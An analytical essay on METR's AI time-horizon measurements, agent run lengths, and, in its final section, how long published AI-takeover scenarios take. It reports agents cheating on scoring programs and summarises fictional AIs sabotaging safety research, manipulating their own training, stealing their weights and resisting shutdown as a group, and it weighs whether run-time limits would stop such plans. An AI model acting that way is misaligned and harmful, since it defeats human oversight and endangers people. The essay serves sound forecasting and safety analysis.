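METR first published time horizons in March 2025 and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | First published | Original tasks | Larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
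| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | March 2025 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
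| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min, after a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | 16 hours or more, beyond the reliable range |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% from one column to the next, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this mattered less. Still, two of the five models it compared on the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software.

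METR corrected its Opus 4.6 estimate in March 2026. It had been fitting its curves with a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, this moved the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high.

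The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on where the trend starts. In the January analysis, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Those rates correspond to growth by a factor of about 4, 7 and 17 per year. The choice of tasks has a smaller effect. With the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

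The growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, was an obvious candidate for the cause of the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and could no longer grow so much faster than the rest of the budget.

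### Why the old tasks stopped working above 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent often fails, and it no longer had enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The larger set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but none over 30 hours. For a model with a horizon near 16 hours, METR had very little data on tasks longer than the horizon, so the fitted curve depended heavily on its assumed shape.

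Even at 12 hours, the estimates had become so fragile that a model could gain hours of measured horizon by being good at one kind of problem. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, several of which Opus 4.6 solved far more often than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found the scores legitimate and noted that Opus 4.6 was especially good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench.

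*How to game the METR plot* had described the same weakness in the original tasks. By its count, only six tasks took between two and four hours, and most of them were cybersecurity contests. The post argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon just by training on such contests. METR's extra tasks made this harder in the middle of the range and considerably narrowed its confidence interval for Opus 4.5. The problem remained at the upper end of the range, which was now a dozen hours instead of a few.

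### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a longer set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents the results and puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or a factor of 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 per year. METR's data therefore don't show the slowdown that some had predicted for 2026.

The new set contains tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially on some of the work, but did worse when a task required judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers rated none of the designs useful. Models were also worse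 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are getting better at this kind of work too. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A program can score a programming task the same way every time, but researchers can disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, and it may take months to find out who was right.

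The way developers train models plausibly explains the gap between the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt, as it can in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. The horizon therefore measures performance on the kind of work that current training suits best.

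### Clean tasks and real work

Critics have long objected that METR's tasks are too tidy. The tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, unlike real jobs, which depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. METR largely agrees. Its first paper on time horizons found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that they did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

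METR responds that similar exponential trends appear in other fields, although the horizons differ enormously. A critic quoted by Transformer, a news site about AI, is unconvinced because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI developers train their models heavily for all of them. If every benchmark overstates progress for the same reasons, their agreement is only weak evidence that the trend is real.

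Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which is a more direct test. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with an estimate of what METR would measure, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The estimated 80% horizon for the best models on September 1, 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its own research tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

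Part of that gap exists because the 26.7 hours are for the best models available, which may not be the ones the companies measured. When Naam compares like with like, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still very large. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

One reply is that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, which would lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Take the earlier agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and suppose that 15% of its assignments are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80 ÷ 0.85). Its 80% horizon drops from 8 hours to about 1.6, and its 50% horizon from 40 hours to about 26. If more than 20% of assignments were impossible, no agent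 could reach 80% at any task length, so none would have an 80% horizon.

Naam also considers the replies that the index may be a poor way to estimate METR's horizons, and that Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work, may be far ahead of the other two companies. The comparison also relies on an estimate above 16 hours, the length at which METR stopped trusting its old set of tasks. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight. But METR's own results with messy work suggest the same pattern as OpenAI's, so an agent given an ordinary 20-hour job will probably succeed less often than METR's curve implies.

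### Human times, measured and guessed

The human times are less reliable than a chart in hours suggests. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more. Experts supplied the times for 29% of tasks in the whole set, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Even measured times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses within a factor of four. Someone could easily guess 2 hours or 20 hours for a task whose true length is 6 hours.

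These errors make horizons near the upper end too long. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are disproportionately people who had a lucky day. METR simulated the effect by adding more noise to its data and working backwards, and found that removing the noise might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although anything from 0% to 60% was possible. In a simpler check that treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't account for the long horizons.

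An error in the opposite direction makes METR's horizons too short. METR averages only people's successful attempts, but a person who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Since the corrections are similar in size but opposite in direction, it is hard to say whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall, even for the tidy tasks they cover.

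### Cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, reads some by hand, and has several people check the flagged ones before changing a score. Its January revision also changed or removed tasks, some because they were too easy to cheat on.

How METR counts cheating can change a horizon by hours. Suppose an agent passes half of its 40-hour tasks but cheats on half of those it passes. If every pass counts, its horizon is 40 hours. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate at 40 hours is 25%, and with a β of 0.6 its horizon is only about 11 hours. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating affected its score.

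If attempts that involve cheating count as failures, the result can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have, so neither method is clearly right. The lower figure, which treats cheating as failure, is the better guide for someone who wants the work done, because a false result is no use to them.

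### Is the growth rate sound?

METR's critics have cast much more doubt on the absolute horizons than on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. If METR's human times were all wrong by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

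An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings (log₂ 2.3 ≈ 1.2). At the current pace, an error of that size would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from METR's public data. If they did, the human times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons are growing faster than METR estimates.

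Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a different assumption in October 2026. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced it with

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*),

where α is the ability of the AI and *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of *f*, which is the same for every AI. If METR's assumption held, *f* would be a straight line.

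Using results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, they found that *f* is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted the results of held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

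The flat stretch may partly explain the very short doubling time since 2024. GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes, in the middle of that stretch, so a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in horizon for the models that followed it. This doesn't explain the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, because both models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, and their estimates do not use release dates.

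METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data for AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later analysis of the January data, found four reasonable growth models that fit the past data about equally well and give very different forecasts.

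## Comparing task length with run time, and how fast each is growing

An agent with a time horizon of 40 hours doesn't necessarily run for 40 hours, because the horizon is measured in human working time. According to METR, agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. This is largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up less. Many also write code faster than people.

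METR does not publish exact run times because they vary greatly with which company serves the model and how the agent is set up. For example, when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped harnesses on the same exam questions, Fable 5.1 typically wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex as in Claude Code, at the same speed of about 80 tokens a second.

### From human time to run time

A simple formula connects the two quantities:

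*R* = *H*/*s* + *W* + *L*,

where *R* is the run time, *H* is the time a skilled person would spend on the work, and *s* is the agent's speed-up over that person. *W* is the time the agent waits for tools, tests and people, and *L* is the time it loses to retries. With a 40-hour task, a speed-up of 8, 3 hours of waiting and 2 hours of retries, the run lasts 40/8 + 3 + 2 = 10 hours. The agent does the work itself eight times as fast as a person but finishes only four times as soon. If the person's 40 hours already include waiting for the same tests, that time has to come out of *H* first, or the formula counts it twice.

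Another job might need only 8 hours of human work, but 30 hours of waiting for experiments to finish and an hour of retries.

| Job | Run time at a speed-up of 8 | At 16 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours of human work, 3 of waiting, 2 of retries | 10 hours | 7.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 8 hours of human work, 30 of waiting, 1 of retries | 32 hours | 31.5 hours | 31.1 hours |

The second job involves a fifth of the human work but runs more than three times as long. Making the agent ten times faster nearly halves the first run and shortens the second by less than 3%. (The table holds retries fixed for simplicity, though a faster agent would probably get through those sooner too.)

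Everyday programming falls between these cases. Tools took about 60% of the time in the requests Zhu and colleagues logged, so doubling the model's speed would have cut the total by at most 20%.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes runs that probably involved much more waiting. In 153 unattended runs, agents based on 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. To test an idea, an agent usually had to train the model at least once on a machine with eight GPUs, and to claim a record it had to train the model eight times. Writing code faster would not have shortened the training itself. The longest run, by Fable 5, took 8.7 days of agent time, or about 209 hours.

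Time lost to retries is harder to isolate. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of how well agents analyse biological images, runs with very low scores took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least half marks. Much of the gap probably comes from hard tasks, which take longer and fail more often, rather than from retries. Among runs of the same task, the longer ones scored about as well as the shorter ones.

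The formula also applies only to runs that finish the job. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and the failed runs can have almost any length. *ClawBench* (2026), which gave agents 153 everyday online tasks, found that some failed runs stopped after almost no actions while others continued until the 30-minute limit.

### How much faster agents are than people

The few datasets that time people and agents on the same tasks give very different speed-ups. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports the largest speed-up. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people, a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.883) ≈ 8.5. They took 96.4% fewer actions, or about one for every 28 human actions. The average agent action therefore took over three times as long as a human one (0.117 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 3.3). This supports METR's explanation that agents save time mainly by doing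 less.

On ClawBench, agents were slower than people. The median time was 266 seconds for people, 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 621 for Qwen 3.5, so *s* was less than half. The agents' successful runs took even longer, so failed attempts don't explain the difference. Sonnet's median run had 61 browser actions, at roughly ten seconds each.

Agents do even worse in games. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72.0% of the games, and the best agent in 31.7%. But on the benchmark's web tasks with unfamiliar rules and detailed instructions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%.

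An agent seems to save the most time when one action, such as running a script, replaces dozens of human ones, and it loses time when every click needs a separate call to the model. So no single speed-up factor can convert human time into run time for all kinds of work. An agent might write a company's software eight times as fast as a person but take longer than a person to fill in the forms to register the company.

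None of these comparisons shows how much faster an agent would be at a job that takes a person 40 hours. ClawBench's tasks take people a few minutes. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, people charged an average of $24.79 per task, which suggests a few hours of work at most. An eightfold speed-up is plausible for a long programming task, but it is an extrapolation from shorter tasks.

Models' own estimates are somewhat lower. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as the model itself would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times. Neither figure is a measurement, and in the main experiment Sol's forecasts of its own run times were typically about three times too high.

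There is better evidence that longer tasks lead to longer runs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that were easiest for people, but on none of the hardest. Tasks that took 301 to 450 steps made up 18.9% of the easiest group and 42.9% of the hardest.

### Why better agents can have shorter or longer runs

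If the job stays the same, a better model usually finishes it sooner. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. The Fable group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up in human working time. The agents' own run times may have changed by a different factor.

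But people may respond to a better model by giving it more to do. In Prime Intellect's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run lasted 6.1 days and reduced the training to 3,042 steps. Fable 5 was down to 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so its run would have been much shorter if the target had been 3,042. The goal, however, was to keep reducing the number of steps, and Prime Intellect generally extended only each model's most promising run beyond the first day. Fable's run became the longest of all and ended at 2,726 steps.

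Parallel agents also shorten runs. Suppose in the ten-hour example, four subagents can share half of the five hours of active work. The active work then takes 2.5 + 2.5/4 ≈ 3.1 hours, and the whole run takes 8.1 hours instead of 10. The agents still do five hours of active work in total, so cumulative agent-hours stay the same.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. For every human workday, its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays, or about 25 agent-hours. This figure measures running time, not research output, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. Like the daily totals for Codex, it also adds parallel runs together.

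Harder assignments, by contrast, lengthen runs. OpenAI says its systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of Codex users who had requested work that would take a person at least eight hours in a single message grew twelvefold in five months. Greater trust also lengthens runs, because the agent stops less often when users approve its actions automatically.

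People may also choose different kinds of work when they have agents. In an update on its studies of developer productivity, METR (2026) reports that some developers favoured tasks suited to AI when they could use agents. Average run length could therefore change because the work changed, even if the agents and users' trust in them stayed the same.

How fast runs lengthen depends on the balance between these pressures. Suppose people always assign tasks at the limit of the agent's horizon, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the speed-up doubles every 12 months. Ignoring waiting and retries, run time would then double every 1/(1/3.6 − 1/12) ≈ 5.1 months. If the speed-up grew as fast as the horizon, run time would stay the same.

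### Growth rates for each series

If a quantity grows from *a* to *b* in *t* months, its doubling time is *t*/log₂(*b*/*a*). The longest reported run grew from 7 hours in May 2025 to 264 hours (11 days) in September 2026. That is 5.2 doublings in 16 months, or one every 3.1 months.

| Series | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Selected record runs, from May 2025 | 7 to 264 hours in 16 months | 3.1 months |
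| Selected record runs, from September 2025 | 30 to 264 hours in 11 to 12 months | about 3.5 to 3.8 months |
| Longest run by one main agent | 30 to 209 hours in about 11 months | 3.9 months |
| 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn | 25 to 45 minutes in just over 3 months, then a decline | 3.9 months during the rise |
| Median Claude Code turn | stayed between 40 and 55 seconds | no clear growth |
| METR's 50% time horizon | estimated from many models | 3.6 months in the November 2026 update |

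The first two rows leave out Cursor's code migration, which had lasted more than three weeks by January 2026. If it is included, the longest reported duration rises from 7 to at least 504 hours in eight months, a doubling time of 1.3 months or less. The longest reported duration has not risen since, because the 11-day Fermat proof was shorter. Someone could use the same reports to argue for explosive growth or for no growth.

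The doubling time for one main agent depends just as much on which runs are counted. From Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours in September 2025 to the 35-hour kernel run in May 2026, it was about three years. Adding Fable 5's 209-hour run in August shortens it to less than four months. Prime Intellect's harness restarted failed sessions and repeated the goal when an agent got stuck, so part of the jump may come from the harness and the budget rather than the model.

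The 99.9th-percentile turn has a consistent definition, but the recorded increase in its length is less than one doubling. Anthropic's comparison with METR's horizon uses a figure of about 42 minutes. If that was the level in mid-February, the doubling time since late September was about six months, not four. The records Baumann and colleagues collected from other users fluctuated during 2026 without rising steadily.

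The median turn length hardly changed in either Anthropic's data or Baumann and colleagues' data. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown almost fivefold between January and September 2026.

### Which series is a trend

METR's time horizon is the best candidate for a trend because METR applies one definition to many models and publishes the uncertainty in its estimates. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14% but the doubling time barely changed. However, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about half of METR's original estimate, so the evidence is stronger for rapid growth than for any fixed rate.

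None of the run-length series provides comparable evidence of growth. The record runs are a handful of cases, and the companies used different team sizes, harnesses and tasks. The 99.9th percentile rose for only about three months, which is too short to establish a trend, and the mix of users changed soon afterwards. The firmest result about actual run length is that the median stayed flat, but this covers only interactive programming.

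Several of the doubling times fall between three and four months, close to METR's. If record runs use tasks near the limit of what agents can do, and the speed-up stays constant, run times should grow about as fast as the horizon. But the match is weak evidence that run length is following the horizon, because the record series can give almost any growth rate, depending on which cases it includes.

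The median turn length can stay flat while the horizon grows tenfold in a year, because most interactive requests are small and don't take longer when a model becomes able to do week-long tasks. A faster model may even finish them sooner. Any effect of the growing horizon should appear first in the longest turns and in background jobs, which the usage records mostly leave out.

The longest turns are consistent with the benchmark evidence. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is nearly five hours of human work. To finish that much work in a 42-minute turn, an agent would have to work about 7 times as fast as a human, which is within the range that the timed comparisons suggest.

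The record runs fit less well. If an agent works 8 times as fast as a person, 264 hours of active work by a single agent would correspond to 2,112 hours of human work, about a year in a full-time job. That is far longer than any task in METR's January set. The Fermat project's use of dozens of agents, with Lean checking every proof, explains much of the mismatch. A project can last much longer than you would expect from an agent's horizon if it consists of many smaller tasks and a reliable test catches the failures.

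Fable's 209-hour run had a similar advantage, since every training run returned a score. But its steps also built on each other to some extent, as in METR's example of a genuinely long task, debugging a complex system, where new problems make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. When Fable could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that had each made the result worse alone, and found pairs that improved it. One late re-test of this kind saved 31 training steps.

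## Scenarios and projections: when one run could last as long as a takeover plan

Several published scenarios describe AI systems taking control away from people, and some give enough dates to work out how long the takeover lasts. Run length is best compared with the time from the AI's first hostile step to the point at which people can no longer regain control. Deaths may come years later, when the AI no longer faces real opposition. The scenarios show what their authors find plausible, and whether the plan depends on one long-running instance, many copies or a succession of models, but they are not evidence of how long a real takeover would take.

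### How long the plans take

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timetable, in a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In its "race" ending, a model named Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging safety research by September 2027. An oversight committee votes 6–4 in October to keep using it. By November, Agent-4 has built a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. December is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, so the takeover lasts three to four months.

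The AIs then wait until mid-2030 before killing almost everyone, about 33 months after the sabotage began. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the authors had no strong view on the exact length of this gap. They assumed that an AI already in control would lose little by waiting and would want to be sure it could survive without human workers. In the story, building the necessary robots and factories takes most of 2028 and 2029. Lifland still puts the point of no return at the end of 2027.

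Even the shorter interval is uncertain. *AI 2027* says that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. If the takeover's pace changed by the same factor, it would last between about three weeks and 20 months.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells the story of an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the timeline. Sable takes its first hostile step during a 16-hour overnight test, arranging its reasoning so that the next round of training will spread its plan to later versions. The company releases it days later. Sable steals its own weights and gathers resources for two months. After another three months, it focuses mainly on rival AIs and sabotages their development. It then designs a virus, and a pandemic begins shortly afterwards.

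That adds up to more than five months before the pandemic, not counting the theft, the sabotage or Sable's tampering with the company's next model, for which the guide gives no duration. Six months into the pandemic, resistance to AI automation has disappeared. The story has no stated point of no return, but people have probably lost control by about the end of the first year. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the laboratory.

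Yudkowsky and Soares chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website. They considered it entirely plausible that Sable could have improved itself to superintelligence straight after the overnight test, skipping the months in between. Another page, *Resources for Part II*, adds that the story is not a prediction and that the outcome is easier to foresee than the path.

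Other well-known accounts have no timetable. Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, assumes that AIs coordinate against people and asks whether they could win. Its only relevant duration, "about a year", comes from a calculation about computing power. If training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running one takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training could run the AI for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, or 3.6 billion copies for a month each. The calculation measures the copies' total running time and does not estimate how long the AIs would need to win.

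Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways of losing control. In one, AI systems that pursue easily measured targets gradually displace human judgement, and people may never agree that something has gone wrong. In the other, many automated systems that have been seeking influence fail in a rapid cascade, probably during a war, a natural disaster or some other crisis. These systems might spend years gaining influence before the cascade.

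The two years in the title of Josh Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* appear to be the time until a takeover, which may differ from the time between a first hostile step and the loss of control.

| Work | First hostile step | Time until people lose control | What continues the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | sabotage of safety research, by September 2027 | 3 to 4 months | many copies and successive models |
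| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from SuperSummary | manipulation of its own training, overnight | not stated, probably within about a year | one central instance, many copies and a modified model |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | not dated | not stated | a very large population of copies |
| *What failure looks like*, gradual version | no clear first step | no clear end point | many different systems |
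| *What failure looks like*, sudden version | systems break down after a local shock | rapid, but not stated | many different systems |

Sable's story comes closest to needing one very long run. After the theft, an unmonitored central instance runs continuously and coordinates the others. That instance would have to run for at least five months to reach the start of the pandemic, and nearly three years to reach superintelligence. But the run in which Sable forms its plan lasts only 16 hours. The plan outlasts that run because the company trains its effects into the weights.

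A takeover scenario may not even need a central instance. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a 40-minute video changed the book's story. In the book, Sable is a single mind spread over 200,000 chips, with something like human long-term memory. The video uses many separate copies and has Sable retrain its own weights. The video's makers wanted an AI closer to current models, and they argue that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily require a major change in how AI systems work.

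In *AI 2027*, the takeover doesn't depend on any single copy of an AI continuing to run. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens constantly in their work, but the group of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself, much as a company does while its employees come and go. By the time of the killing in 2030, two further systems have replaced Agent-4.

### Projecting today's runs forward

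Suppose that run length keeps doubling at a constant rate. The time until a run lasts as long as a given plan is then

*M* = *D* × log₂(*P*/*R*),

where *M* is the number of months until they match, *D* is the doubling time in months, *P* is the length of the plan and *R* is the present run length. The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the run from the plan.

A 90-day plan is 90/11 ≈ 8.2 times as long as the eleven-day Fermat proof run, which is about three doublings. Starting from that run, run length would reach 90 days in about 11 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in about 21 months if it doubles every 7 months.

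Both rates come from METR and describe growth in task length, measured in human working time, not growth in run time. The 7-month rate is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the 3.6-month rate is from the report Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. Using these rates to project run length is an assumption, made because no run-length series is consistent enough to calculate a rate from.

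The table gives the results in months, with the 3.6-month rate first and the 7-month rate second. Its middle row starts from the run in which Fable 5 spent 8.7 days improving the training of a small language model.

| Starting point | Until 90 days | Until one year | Until three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days, by a team (September 2026) | 11 or 21 | 18 or 35 | 24 or 46 |
| 8.7 days, by one main agent (August 2026) | 12 or 24 | 19 or 38 | 25 or 49 |
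| 45 minutes, the 99.9th-percentile Claude Code turn (January 2026) | 41 or 80 | 49 or 95 | 54 or 106 |

If a projection starts from the Fermat proof, the first 90-day run would come between August 2027 and June 2028, and the first one-year run between March 2028 and August 2029. If it starts from the 45-minute turn, one interactive turn in a thousand would last 90 days or more by a date between mid-2029 and late 2032. That last result is hard to take seriously, because it would require people to start ordinary conversations with a coding agent and regularly wait three months for the reply.

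Small errors in the starting length matter little. If the right figure were 5.5 days instead of 11, every date would be one doubling time later. A plan five times as long adds about 2.3 doublings, or 8 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. An error in the doubling time matters more, because the number of months is proportional to it.

### How well the projection holds up

The formula fits past runs badly, projecting growth that is much too slow or too fast depending on the starting point. Rakuten's job in May 2025 lasted seven hours. Projecting from there to September 2026 gives a record of 34 hours at the 7-month rate and about 150 hours at the 3.6-month rate, but the actual record was 264 hours. Cursor's code migration had lasted more than three weeks by January 2026. Projecting from there at the 3.6-month rate gives a 90-day run by about September 2026, but no report since then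 describes one.

Record runs depend on what people decide to attempt. An agent's harness can already keep a process going for 90 days with compaction, restarts and timed wake-ups, and a company could afford the run. At the price Tirmazi and colleagues used for Claude Fable 5, $5 for 100,000 tokens of output, writing continuously at 60 tokens a second for 90 days would cost about $23,000. Rereading the context at every step would add to that, perhaps a great deal. A 90-day run could therefore start now, years before the slower projections, if someone had a reason to pay for it. It might also come later than the faster projections, because most jobs take much less time.

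A record is also a poor guide to ordinary runs. The median Claude Code turn stayed at about 45 seconds while the records climbed, so it has no doubling time to put into the formula. And one successful run doesn't show that the next will succeed. Suppose half of all 11-day runs stay on course to the end and the daily risk of going off course is constant. Then only 0.5^(90/11), or about 0.3%, of 90-day runs would stay on course. The true figure might be far higher or lower, because good tests and notes could reduce the risk as the work goes on, and repeated compaction could increase it. For a takeover, or any other project that allows only one attempt, the share of runs that stay on course matters much more than the record.

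The projection also assumes that an agent that is still running is still making progress. But an agent can sleep through most of a run, as one did in Bottleneck Labs' business trial, and even active agents may have little left to gain. On the EdgeBench curve, with the illustrative values used earlier (a β of 1 and half of the maximum score after two hours), an agent would reach 99.2% of its maximum score after 11 days and 99.9% after 90 days, a gain of less than one percentage point.

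A takeover plan might not level off like that, since it involves many different jobs, each of which can open up new ones. A more informative milestone than the first 90-day run would therefore be the first such run to achieve something in its last week that a fresh agent could not. ByteDance's team made that kind of comparison over 12 hours. A 90-day version would be expensive, but it would show whether the agent was still making useful progress or only still running.

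### Does run length limit a takeover at all?

Whether these dates matter depends on what keeps an AI's plan going. One side of the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* supposes that an AI's goal depends on its context. If so, the AI would have to finish any plan that nobody assigned before its run ended. A company could then gain real protection against months-long plans by limiting every run to a few hours.

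Some of the scenario writers accept a related limit. Lifland recalled on AXRP that when he and Kokotajlo began the project, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except work that required progress over a great many steps. In *AI 2027*, an earlier model called Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself, but how well it would pursue its goals "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt". Agent-2 may lack the skill to stay effective for weeks, which training could improve but a longer time limit would not.

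The main objection is that goals can outlast the run in which they arise. Kokotajlo and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares base their stories on this, although they do not discuss run length itself. Karnofsky's argument does not need a long run either, if the copies share an aim. A goal could pass from one run to the next through the weights, cooperating copies or stored memory, though each route has its own difficulties.

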